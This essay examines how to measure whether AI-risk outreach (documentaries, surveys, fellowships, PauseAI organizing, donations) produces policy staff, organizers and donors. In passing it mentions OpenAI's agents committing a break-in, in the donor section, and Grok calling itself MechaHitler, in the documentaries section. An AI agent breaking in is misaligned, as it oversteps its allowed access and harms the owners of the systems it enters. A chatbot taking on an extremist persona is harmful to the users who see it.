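Surveys can measure whether outreach changes people's minds, a step between watching and acting. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly through newspapers and magazines, said in reply to Abramovitch and Chen that the group surveys people who have seen one of its articles or videos and counts those who changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. On average, 22% did so and kept the new view. Applying that rate to the group's whole audience gives about 1.8 million people. The audience figure comes mostly from newspaper circulation,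 which he thinks is probably too high, and people in a survey are likely to read more carefully than someone leafing through a paper. Even so, a change of mind is much closer to political support than a minute of watch time. A project on Manifund proposed a similar check for YouTube, using eight watch parties to compare the platform's engagement figures with what viewers had understood.

### Two documentaries by AI in Context

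80,000 Hours started its video program to cause career changes, raise the status of ideas about AI risk and motivate people to act. The first documentary, released in July 2025, dramatized *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. The second, released that October, was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. Messinger (2025), head of video at 80,000 Hours, published the videos' costs and results in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*.

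| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Stated cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The first cost per hour is correct, but the second should be $0.42 ($174,000 divided by 419,000 hours), slightly more than stated. The treatment of staff time matters more than this small correction. Each video took about 450 staff hours, and the totals include roughly $110,000 for that time, or $244 an hour. For the first video, Abramovitch had used a figure of $75,200 from the same team, for a total of $126,000. Neither version is wrong, but a funder comparing channels has to value staff time the same way for all of them.

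The low price per hour also owes a lot to luck. The team expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. At 50,000 views of the same average length, each hour would have cost about $20 instead of 11 cents. Before the second video came out, Messinger warned that one big success was a poor basis for predicting the next and that results would probably fall back toward the average. The second video cost more and drew less than a third of the views. That was still a great success by the team's original expectations, but anyone funding a new channel should budget for something nearer those expectations than 8.9 million views.

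An hour of video is also worth less to 80,000 Hours than an hour spent reading its website because, according to Messinger, viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and they watch more passively. But most of them would never have found 80,000 Hours by themselves, which raises the counterfactual effect. She thinks reasonable estimates of the value of an hour of video range from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour of reading. On those estimates, the equivalent of one hour of reading cost between about $0.33 and $33 for the first video, and between about $1.25 and $125 for the second. The hundredfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the value of the viewing, and it is far wider than the difference in cost between the two videos.

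Messinger says that even at 1/300 the cost is at the lower end of the range for programs that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, but she doesn't give the figures for those programs. For a rough comparison, 80,000 Hours' accounts show that in 2024 it spent $10.38 million and recorded about 579,000 hours of engagement with its content, or $18 an hour. That overstates the cost of an hour, because much of the money went to career advice and a job board, and the hours don't include time people spent using those. Both videos cost more per hour than this average at the pessimistic end, the second seven times as much, and far less at the optimistic end.

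Narrowing the range would require knowing who watched and what they did next. Messinger wrote that the team lacked good data on either and wasn't sure what it wanted viewers to do. When a reader asked what the videos were supposed to achieve, she replied in January 2026 that the team had no end metric and so did not know how much impact it was having. She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to share an answer within a quarter or two.

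Messinger had not given the answer in a public comment by the end of November 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that the second video had passed three million views and that the video team had doubled to four people, but it includes no measure of impact. The third documentary, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at least came with clearer next steps and a new web page to guide viewers toward them. Clicks on such a page can show how many viewers took a first step.

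### Why 80,000 Hours cut its advertising

80,000 Hours has judged another kind of broad outreach much more strictly. It spent $4.8 million from 2023 to mid-2025 on social media advertisements and on paying YouTubers to recommend it, according to its review of the period. The results mostly met or beat expectations, but an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting "particularly promising users" cheaply enough. 80,000 Hours then cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and shifted its effort to unpaid promotion of its content, starting with video.

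The review doesn't explain how the analysis defined a promising user or how much each one cost. *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience*, a post about an earlier round of marketing, says that most of the advertisements targeted students and graduates of top English-speaking universities, though some went much broader. Eighteen months after one set of advertisements, 80,000 Hours found 70 people who had discovered the organisation through them and said their career plans had changed as a result. The 2025 analysis probably looked for career changes too, which would include people who went into policy or operations but not people who became more concerned voters.

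This is a fair test for an organization that exists to change careers. It shows that an audience can grow quickly without bringing in enough of the people a funder wants, but not that advertising fails to build political support, which these advertisements weren't trying to do. The newsletter grew from about 429,000 subscribers to 563,000 during 2024. Even if marketing brought in all the new subscribers, they cost about $22 each, and 80,000 Hours still decided that too few were promising. The first documentary gained 197,000 YouTube subscribers at about 81 cents each, which is much cheaper, but 80,000 Hours hasn't said how many of them are promising.

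The documentary's audience may be better than an advertisement's, because people chose to watch the documentary, whereas an advertisement interrupts them. In the discussion of Abramovitch and Chen's estimate, Nanda said he would be shocked if paid advertisements reached equally good people. Chen agreed, but thought advertisements might still suit a campaign meant to reach people who had never heard of AI risk.

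The two kinds of outreach also depend on each other. Messinger lists an announcement to the newsletter's 500,000 subscribers among the reasons for the first documentary's success, and years of paid marketing had helped build that list. The $160,000 doesn't include the cost of that marketing. 80,000 Hours reports that newsletter growth slowed and website visits fell after the cut. It has since set up a small paid marketing team, whose tasks include improving metrics.

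Asking both audiences the same question would allow a direct comparison. 80,000 Hours asked people who had come through its advertisements whether their career plans had changed after 18 months. Viewers of the first documentary will reach the 18-month mark in January 2027, and the same survey could also ask them whether they had given money, volunteered or contacted a legislator.

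## Tracing policy and operations staff back to outreach

Asking people who already work in policy or operations how they got there is usually quicker than surveying viewers. Even a very successful video may have led only a few dozen people to such a job, so nearly all the answers to a viewer survey will come from people whose careers never changed.

### What to ask a new hire

An employer or a fellowship can put four questions on its application form:

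1. Where did you first come across the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous, and in what year?
2. What mattered most in your decision to look for work on it?
3. What was the last step you took before applying here?
4. What would you probably be doing two years from now if the thing you named in question 2 had never happened?

The form should also record whether the job is in research, policy or operations, because the argument for broad outreach is mainly about the last two.

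One person can give a different answer to each of the first three questions. In a comment on Roman's map of the talent pipeline, a mid-career grantmaker wrote that AI safety had been vaguely on their radar for years. They became serious about it when they saw a LinkedIn advert for jobs at Coefficient Giving. They wrote to a college classmate working there, who encouraged them to apply and sent links to career advice. Coefficient turned them down because they had no track record in the field. They then worked through the links and completed an intensive BlueDot course. They thought there was very little chance they would have done any of this without the classmate's messages.

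Suppose a video caused the vague awareness and an employer hires this person next year. The video gets the credit on the first question, the classmate or perhaps the advert on the second, and the course on the third. The video's funder and the course provider could each truthfully report this person as one hire.

Only the fourth question is about the counterfactual effect, and it asks people to guess what they would have done otherwise. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* partly avoids this problem by using the career plans and AI safety experience that people described when they applied to the course. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Two years later, 123 graduates, or 37% of the cohort, were working more or less full time on AI safety, including 18 who had already been doing so when the course began. BlueDot compared the 2022 plans with answers to a 2024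 survey and estimated that 20 of the 123 would not have been in the field without the course. It believes it helped the remaining 85 who weren't already in the field find good openings.

The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £146,000 for the cohort. That is £1,200 for each graduate working in the field, or £7,300 for each of the 20 who would not be working in it without the course. Those 20 are 16% of the graduates in the field, a little above the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed when it estimated BlueDot's impact. BlueDot decided for itself who counted, and one critic pointed out that working on AI safety is not the same as having an impact on it. The course was also technical, so the 16% may not hold for people heading into policy.

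Although a video has no application form, the newsletter or course it recommends can include one. *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* reports that the post reached professionals who had not yet found a way into the field, and that many of the calls that followed were spent explaining what AI safety is. It concludes that an intake form should have been introduced sooner. Such a form could also have recorded each person's profession and plans, for comparison with their job two years later.

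### What the surveys have found

The most direct test of the central claim for broad outreach would be to ask staff of every kind how they entered the field, and see whether policy and operations staff name broad outreach more often than researchers do. No large survey has published that comparison. Existing surveys report results for all jobs together, and some cover effective altruism rather than AI.

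The closest evidence is a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, which Asya describes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Asya works on the foundation's capacity-building team, which funds programs that bring people into the field. The 329 respondents worked on preventing global catastrophes or seemed likely to, and they included staff at AI companies and policy organizations. Each listed, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their career. University groups were the most common answer at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Sixty percent of respondents named something the capacity-building team was funding.

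People also often mentioned writing for a general audience. Six writers, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, had 101 mentions between them, against 82 for university groups, although one person could name several writers. Much of this writing is about ethics or charity. Some of it also reached readers through personal contact. Of eight people whose career stories Asya collected, two began with a book that somebody gave them when they arrived at university.

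No YouTube channel is on the published list, whose smallest entries have five mentions. But three of the roughly 50 people in Abramovitch's poll about YouTubers credited Robert Miles with their career, and at that rate he would have had about 20 mentions among the survey's 329 people. The discrepancy is probably mostly because the two groups differed and a question about YouTubers brings YouTubers to mind. The survey also came two years before the first AI in Context documentary and MIRI's book, so it can't measure the effect of the recent, much larger outreach.

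An earlier survey shows more clearly how much the results depend on the wording. In 2020 Open Phil, as Coefficient Giving was then called, measured influence in four ways and got somewhat different rankings. When respondents chose their own top factors, about 62% of the 867 answers were things like a supportive family or an open-minded temperament, rather than a particular person, organization, publication or forum. When respondents picked three influences from a list of 34, organizations got about 10 percentage points more of the credit than on the other measures, and the analyst wasn't sure why. Open Phil could see who had given each answer, and it advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking. OpenAI also ranked high, because its employees tended to say that it had increased their impact. A survey of staff at a few organizations will likewise favor those organizations.

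The 2024 EA Survey, with 2,078 respondents, asked where people first heard of effective altruism and what had been important in getting them involved.

| | First heard (one answer) | Important for getting involved (any number) |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% |
| Personal contact | 17.9% | 45% |
| Local or university group | about 8% | 30.6% |

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours cites the second figure as evidence of its influence. But 18.5% of respondents had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers its share from 15.8% to 11.5% on the first question and from 59.2% to 53.2% on the second. A survey that recruits respondents through a YouTube channel would likely have a similar bias in the channel's favor, probably a larger one.

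Only 2% of men and 0.4% of women in the EA Survey first heard of effective altruism through videos other than TED talks. More people, 136, first heard of it through podcasts, and half of them named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. That one mass-market program therefore introduced about 70 respondents to effective altruism, which is decent evidence that broad media can bring people into a small movement. It is not evidence that those people took up policy or operations.

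A survey form can hide the role of video if it doesn't list video as an answer. 80,000 Hours asked its users how they had first heard of effective altruism, and the most common "Other" answers seemed to be the organization's paid mentions on YouTube and in newsletters, though whoever compiled the results had only skimmed those answers. A form meant to trace outreach should list video as an option and ask which video.

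80,000 Hours also has data on the last step before a job. It knows of 142 people who found a position or other opportunity through its job board in 2024, and thinks the true number could be up to three times higher. Since 2023 its headhunters have run 491 searches and learned of about 24 placements in which the search made a difference. It counted 15 of these, from 2025, only if the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied by another route. This is far better evidence of a counterfactual effect than most outreach can offer, but it gives all the credit to the search and doesn't show why the candidate cared about AI. 80,000 Hours breaks down the job board's placements by employer rather than by type of work.

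BlueDot Impact, which now has more than 10,000 alumni, says on its website that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, the newest figure for course participants. It doesn't define these roles there or separate policy from research.

Coefficient Giving could probably fill the gap with little extra work, since it already knows where its 329 respondents worked, but small samples would limit what it could learn. Suppose that 5% of operations staff came in through a video. A sample of 60 would include three of them on average, and would include none about one time in 20. So if nobody in a sample of 60 names a video, the true share is probably below 5%. Comparing two groups would take far more people. By the usual statistical standards, a survey would need nearly 600 people in each group to distinguish 5% among operations staff from 2% among researchers, and the 2025 count of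 the field found only about 500 non-technical staff. There are far more applicants than staff, which is another reason to put the questions on application forms.

### Fellowships as a way into government

Many newcomers to AI policy enter through a fellowship, where somebody could ask them these questions. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, trains people who know a technology well and places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to its job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place another 35 in 2026. Every fellow had found a placement, and a large majority of alumni had stayed in policy or public service. Most fellows get more than one offer, according to Opportunity Desk's listing for the 2026 round.

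Horizon's 100% placement rate covers only people it has already chosen. It shows that government offices and think tanks want such people, but not how many suitable applicants Horizon turned away. Horizon says its biggest obstacle to growth is its own staff capacity. If that is right, a campaign that doubled the number of applications could improve the quality of the fellows but would leave their number at 35.

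Talos Network does similar work in Europe. About 50 fellows a year go through an eight-week reading group and a week in Brussels, and the best of them get six-month paid placements in think tanks, governments or international bodies. *Support Talos AI policy placements*, a funding appeal by the network, reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, had moved into jobs that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. According to Talos, employers in a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours ranked it second in the world as a source of AI policy talent. One reader of the appeal asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risk than the people employers would have hired instead, which the 70% figure does not show.

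The placements may displace fewer people than ordinary jobs do. Talos funds them at €20,000 for six months, and some would not exist without that money. This increases the value of the funding, but not the value of extra applicants.

Talos's costs give outreach a rough target. Its projected budget for 2026 is €2.5 million, or €50,000 per fellow. If 70% of the fellows go on to relevant jobs, Talos spends about €71,000 for each fellow who does. The first AI in Context documentary cost about $160,000, so on this measure alone it would match Talos if about two of its viewers took policy jobs because of it. This comparison slightly favors outreach, because Talos's budget also pays for a new program for senior professionals and an alumni network. Two people out of several million viewers seems easy to achieve, but it is far too few for an ordinary survey of viewers to detect. The application forms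 of Horizon and Talos might identify them. Those two people would probably need a fellowship as well, so the documentary would deserve only part of the credit.

Neither organization says in these adverts and appeals how many people apply, what share it accepts, or where applicants heard about it. The 2025 complaint about training put the acceptance rate for non-research fellowships at 2% or less. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites an estimate of about 3 to 10% for selective full-time research programs. BlueDot offered places on its 2022 course to 76% of applicants.

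BlueDot's governance course is the most open of the policy routes. It is free, takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks, and requires no technical background or earlier course. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* lists professionals in law, diplomacy, national security and journalism among the people the course is for. A viewer in one of these fields could sign up right after watching. The page names employers of BlueDot alumni, including Horizon and Talos, but doesn't give the number of graduates of this course who found policy work. The course doesn't include a placement, so graduates still have to be accepted by an employer or a fellowship.

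Formal credentials seem to matter less at that point than one might expect. Horizon says it has helped historians, doctors, lawyers and engineers move into public service, and it doesn't require policy experience. Strong candidates need to know their technology, but "deep self-study" can count. However, Horizon's junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time experience and no PhD, can take only think tank placements, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A recent graduate who watches a video this year is therefore unlikely to be working in Congress through Horizon next year.

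Personal networks matter too, but the programs supply many of the contacts. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) says participants will have time with hiring managers and that many past participants went on to other Horizon programs. Talos fellows consistently rate the week in Brussels among the most valuable parts of the fellowship.

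So mass reach can plausibly widen the pool, mostly among people in mid-career. A student interested in AI policy can find a university group, the influence that respondents to the 2023 survey named most often. A 45-year-old trade ministry official has no such group and is more likely to learn about AI risk from a book, a podcast or a colleague. Horizon has begun to recruit such people through a new senior level for those with 12 or more years of experience, and Talos through a program for those with 10 or more. The first cohorts will be small, but asking their members where they first heard about AI risk would be more useful to a funder of broad outreach than asking many more students.

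### Career changers and operations jobs

Operations staff are harder to trace because fewer of them pass through a program where they could be asked how they found the field. Most apply directly for jobs. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an advertisement for an online talk, calls the way into such jobs "largely informal". One exception is GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, a three-month program open to people from operations, events, program management and fundraising.

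The best recent evidence about operations staff comes from the 2026 interviews with professionals trying to enter the field. The interviewees came from operations, but also from technology, policy, law, consulting, government, healthcare, communications and education. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years of experience, called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made.

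The reasons they gave for wanting to move were fear of a catastrophe, a wish to use their experience on something important, and a sense of responsibility strengthened by parenthood, age or working close to the technology. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Others were spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and unpaid projects, some of them at night after work.

Five interviewees thought that public discussion of AI risk was now reaching professionals well outside the existing community. Two others, each with more than 25 years in government or international policy, described groups of colleagues who were also considering moving into work on AI risk. The argument for broad outreach predicts this. But the five also mentioned recent upheaval in government, nonprofit and technology jobs, which had left experienced people looking for work with a mission. The interviews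 can't be used to separate the two causes, and the published account gives people's motives but not which article, video or friend first reached them.

Many candidates got stuck at hiring. Five people on the employers' side described screening questions about the events candidates had attended, the programs they had completed and the vocabulary they used. People pick up those things by spending time in the community, which an outsider with 15 years in finance has had no reason to do. Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered. Three organizations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from elsewhere. Some job descriptions combined unrelated functions or used terms that no other industry uses, so specialists searching for jobs in their own field couldn't find them. One person with about 15 years of experience in digital products said organizations could not identify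 any use for those skills.

Several people told a commenter with more than 20 years in public health that former government employees were a poor fit for AI safety because they were too rigid and bound by rules. These remarks came up in general conversation rather than in decisions about particular jobs, but they could easily discourage people with direct experience of government, which the employers MATS interviewed named as the main gap in governance.

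Seven of the career changers eventually could no longer justify the effort. Five had started projects of their own, such as consultancies or paid services, and three more were considering it. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the interviewers did not separate people who had found work in the field from those still trying. Most of the career changers also came forward because of an earlier article by the interviewers. People who watched one video, felt worried and did nothing more had little reason to read that article.

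A count of hires can miss an outreach campaign's effect. Suppose a documentary persuades 40 experienced managers to apply for operations jobs, and employers reject all of them because they have never attended the right conference. A funder who traced only hires would credit the documentary with nothing. Tracing applicants as well would reveal the 40 managers and the problem in hiring, and the funder might then do better to pay for a short training course than to cancel the next film.

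### Mistakes in tracing

Most published career stories come from people who succeeded. Asya chose people she believed were doing valuable work and asked how they had come to do it. Nonlinear took a similar approach with AI safety researchers, and warned that they were not a random sample and that survivorship bias, the error of studying only those who succeeded, could affect the results. If every successful event organizer once attended a retreat, retreats may be very effective, or many people may have attended one without becoming successful organizers.

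Programs can fix this by asking every applicant the same questions, including those they will reject. Suppose a fellowship has 1,000 applicants and 20 places. Two hundred applicants first heard of AI risk from a video, and one of them gets a place. The other 800 get 19. The success rate is 0.5% for the video's applicants and 2.4% for everyone else, so the video has mostly brought in applications that the program had to read and reject. If five of the 200 had got in, the video's applicants would have done slightly better than the rest. With so few places, a program would need to combine several years of results before trusting the difference.

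Memory is another problem, especially for first contact, which may have happened a decade earlier. People tend to recall a striking event, such as a conference or a conversation, more easily than one of several videos they watched in an evening. They may also reshape the story to suit the career they ended up in. It helps to ask when people apply, rather than a few years into the job, because the events are more recent. Asking for the year of first contact gives a partial check. For example, someone who names a documentary from July 2025 but subscribed to an AI safety newsletter in 2023 must have had earlier contact.

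A video's makers can mistakenly take credit for people who were already heading into the field, because people already interested in AI risk are the most likely to click on a video about it. One of Asya's researchers had believed from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, and another had decided in high school that human-level AI was coming. If either had watched a documentary shortly before applying for a job, they might well have listed it as an influence.

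Measuring earlier exposure helps to separate these people out. Leaf, which runs programs for talented students, asks its finalists how much time they spent in the previous three months with a list of related sources, including 80,000 Hours and effective altruism. Half reported none, and only 6.4% reported more than 10 hours. A video channel could ask new subscribers the same question. If someone who reported zero hours later goes into policy, that is much stronger evidence for the video's influence than if they had reported fifty, although a three-month window would miss interest from years before.

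Tracing can also give outreach too little credit. In the 2024 EA Survey, analysts classified 1,196 descriptions of how people first heard of effective altruism. They attributed 31% to active outreach, such as advertisements and talks, and 24% to material that people had found for themselves. The remaining 45% involved neither, but that group included people who had heard from a friend, and the friend may have heard from a book or a podcast. For applicants who name a friend, the form could include a follow-up question about how that friend first heard.

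## Organizers and donors

Organizers are harder to trace than employees because many never apply for anything. They help with one campaign, take on more work in the next, and may end up running a local group without earning a salary. A funder who wants to know whether a video produced any organizers has to count people at each step.

### From viewer to organizer

PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023 with a server on the chat platform Discord, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. By mid-2026 it had more than 15 national groups and had run on less than $600,000 in total, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for money by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes. These are the group's own figures, and they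 leave out PauseAI US, a separate organization with its own leaders.

PauseAI's appeal doesn't include the size of its audience, so the first two rows below use AI in Context's first documentary instead.

| Stage | Published figure | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | 8.9 million views | AI in Context |
| Subscriber | 197,000 gained | AI in Context |
| Applicant to volunteer | about 200 a month | PauseAI, all countries |
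| Paying member | more than 100 | PauseAI France |
| Person at an organizer training conference | about 80 | PauseAI, Brussels, 2026 |
| Local organizer | ten new local groups in about six months | PauseAI France |
| Paid staff | a small executive team and several country organizers | PauseAI, all countries |

The rows come from different organizations and countries, so dividing one by another doesn't give a true conversion rate. As a rough guide, 200 applications a month is 2,400 a year, or 30 for each person who went to Brussels. PauseAI probably couldn't calculate a better rate, because it had no way to count participation until it introduced a tool for emailing politicians in 2026. In the middle of that year it was still setting up a contact database.

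The conference seems to have been productive. According to da Rui and Fournes, within weeks attendees had founded a Belgian group, held the largest AI safety events in Czechia that year and started a project for volunteer lawyers, and the German group had gained another full-time organizer. Some attendees were already experienced volunteers and might have done these things anyway.

PauseAI Germany starts a local group when a leader comes forward from among the volunteers or PauseAI finds one through effective altruism and AI safety communities. A full-time volunteer helps plan the first event, travels to the city and helps hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call. PauseAI has lost groups when one or two people got busy or moved away, so the national group tries to make sure each new group could survive its leader's departure. Because some organizers come from the existing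 community, a funder can't credit every new local group to public outreach.

Research on older movements suggests that a video alone will seldom produce an organizer. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in whether they knew other participants and had organized before, rather than in how strongly they felt. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that broad exposure can spread small actions, but that people take public stands that require personal sacrifice after repeated contact with others they trust. Freedom Summer was dangerous, though, so personal ties may matter less for work like running a monthly meeting.

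John Sherman was a television producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*. He now runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, Transformer reports. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (2026) profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold, volunteers for PauseAI and helped organize an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. A count of research hires would miss both of them. Mass media clearly prompted Sherman's involvement, but the profile of Rehman says only that she grew worried as she learned more about AI.

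### Turnout at protests

On March 21, 2026, a group called Stop the AI Race marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The video maker Michaël Trazzi organized the march. The marchers wanted each company's chief executive to promise to pause frontier development if all the others did the same.

Estimates of the turnout differ. Campbell (2026), in the local television report *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, put it at dozens, while Transformer estimated between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Stop The AI Race's event page lists 189 people as having gone, but a registration list can include people who didn't come. A march in London the month before drew about 300 people, and PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest so far. PauseAI organized it with groups concerned about the harms AI does today, so some of the 300 probably came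 for other reasons.

These numbers are tiny next to millions of views partly because only people who live nearby can easily come to a march. If 1% of a million viewers live around San Francisco, the video has reached 10,000 possible marchers, and 189 of them would be a respectable turnout of about 2%. An organizer can learn more by asking marchers how they heard about the event and checking how many come to the next meeting.

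### Whether people or money run short

Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that funders have given grassroots groups far too little compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates thinks grassroots work and public communication may be the most underfunded parts of the field, given how urgent they are. On this view, more money would help within weeks, because the time left to slow AI down is probably short. A group that is always short of money may also get used to making small plans and hesitate when it has a chance to do more.

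The piece, published on November 25, is mostly a roundup of the groups. The groups wrote most of the summaries, and nobody has independently checked the claims. Gates, who had earlier founded one such group, Humans in Control, describes many of these views as lightly held.

Budgets support the claim that grassroots groups get little money. In September 2026 Kairos, which builds AI safety training programs, announced that it had raised $50 million, more than 80 times what PauseAI had received in three years. But this gap doesn't prove that giving grassroots groups the next dollar would do more good. Funders may have looked at grassroots work and judged it ineffective or risky.

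PauseAI says that money limits it, not interest. Across the organization, newcomers arrive faster than it can take them in, although some national groups have room. In mid-2026 it expected to run out of money in October. Da Rui and Fournes set out three budgets:

- $300,000 a year would keep the executive team going and pay for two training conferences, but the organization could not grow.
- About $1 million would add five staff, two of them regional organizers, and provide real support for new national groups.
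- About $3.5 million would pay for five regional organizers instead of two, lobbying staff in several countries and PauseAI's first paid publicity campaigns.

PauseAI's list puts paying organizers ahead of buying publicity, which suggests that it has more willing people than it can use. That order is better evidence than the group's claim that it lacks money, because any group asking for money has a reason to make that claim.

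Organizing costs more than these budgets show. Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years, spent two years building PauseAI France full time without pay. If his time was worth $150,000 a year, his unpaid work adds $300,000 to the $600,000 that PauseAI reports. Abramovitch and Chen counted unpaid time when they compared YouTube channels, and a funder who compares PauseAI with a channel should do the same. Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement within two years, though part of that money would pay for work that people now do for free.

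The shortage is of people who will keep leading groups, and paying a salary is one way to get more of them. Humans in Control, which is building support ahead of the 2028 presidential election, is also asking for volunteers who can give time regularly and take charge of something. Its staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams. The organization thinks it is too early to know whether those teams will last without close direction from staff.

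Another video may do little for a group that already has applicants waiting. The first AI in Context documentary cost $160,000, roughly half of PauseAI's minimum annual budget. Before choosing between funding a video and funding PauseAI, a funder could ask PauseAI how many of the 200 people who applied in a given month spoke to someone within two weeks, had done anything after three months, and were still active after a year. If most never got a reply, the group needs an organizer. If they got a prompt reply and drifted away, the group may be attracting the wrong people or giving them too little to do. If everyone who applied is busy with the group's work, the group is ready for more publicity.

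### Large gifts and small ones

Much of the money for AI safety comes from wealth that depends on AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies among the sources. He suspects that the fortunes of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main individual funders, are also heavily exposed to AI.

The sums may soon grow. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Chen notes that Anthropic has since done so.

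Small donations add little by comparison. Coefficient Giving has made a $36 million grant to a single research organization, Redwood Research. Raising that much from the public would take 300,000 people giving $10 a month for a year. PauseAI France, PauseAI's first self-sustaining national group, has just over 100 paying members.

A video that reached one large donor could therefore outweigh thousands of small ones. If 5,000 viewers give $50 each, they give $250,000 in total. A single $10 million gift is 40 times as much, so a one-in-40 chance of reaching such a donor is worth the same on average as all 5,000 small gifts. But rich people interested in AI can also hear about the risk from friends and advisers. If three in four of these donors would have given without the video, the chance has to be one in ten. That seems very high for a single video, and nobody seems to have published a case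 of a video leading to a gift that size.

Books have a better claim to credit for donations. People in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey often named popular authors, so a book may have led to some of the donations that AI company employees now make. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also contributed indirectly to the OpenAI Foundation's grants, because it played a part in the founding of OpenAI. The same reasoning makes the book partly responsible for the race to build advanced AI.

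Small gifts are in principle easier to trace, since a donation form can include the same questions as a job application, but da Rui and Fournes don't report how PauseAI's paying members first heard of it. Gifts for political work are harder to trace. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe AI safety super PACs, which may spend without limit on US elections, as a major funding force by October 2026. One group in that effort, Public First Action, is a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't ask anonymous donors what outreach they saw. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes this lack of disclosure.

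Small donors also offer things that large ones can't. The Secure AI Project, a policy group, says it would welcome individual gifts of any amount because they would show a broader base of support. Each small donor is a possible volunteer and usually a voter.

Their money is more independent too. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement, which supplied much of AI safety's money, has grown too close to AI companies. Redwood Research helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and Stan warns that this kind of scrutiny is starting to depend on the share prices of the companies being scrutinized. Humans in Control accepts gifts from employees of frontier AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives. A group that wants to stop those companies from building something has good reason to refuse their leaders'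 money, and it will need other donors to replace it.

Dues from ordinary members would also hold up better if AI stocks collapsed. Chen asks how likely the leading companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft said that Claude, an AI model, had estimated 10% and that they would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, since AI safety funding would be worth much less in such a world. That might be true of funding for research into dangers that had receded, but a grassroots group would still have salaries to pay.

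### Running a group that anyone can join

Unlike an employer, an open group starts with whoever turns up. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. When data centers come up, for example, the group tries to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction.

PauseAI relies on rules to keep its message consistent as it grows. Every member signs a code of conduct. National groups adopt a common mission and set of public positions, which they can add to but not contradict. They use the PauseAI name under a license that the central organization can withdraw. Local groups pass media requests to the national team, which forwards important ones to the communications director. In mid-2026 PauseAI was still taking control of the web domains and social media accounts that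 its groups depend on. Until it controls them, a group that loses its license could keep its audience.

Katja Grace, a researcher who is starting a membership group called Firebell, wants simpler rules. Under her plan in *Memo* (Grace, 2026), people join by endorsing one statement, that AI poses a dire threat to humanity and that this is an emergency. She would mainly ask them to spread the word. She expects a single statement to reduce drift and make it easier to see when somebody has departed from it. She is also considering a game that records which members brought in others, which would give her better data on recruitment than PauseAI has.

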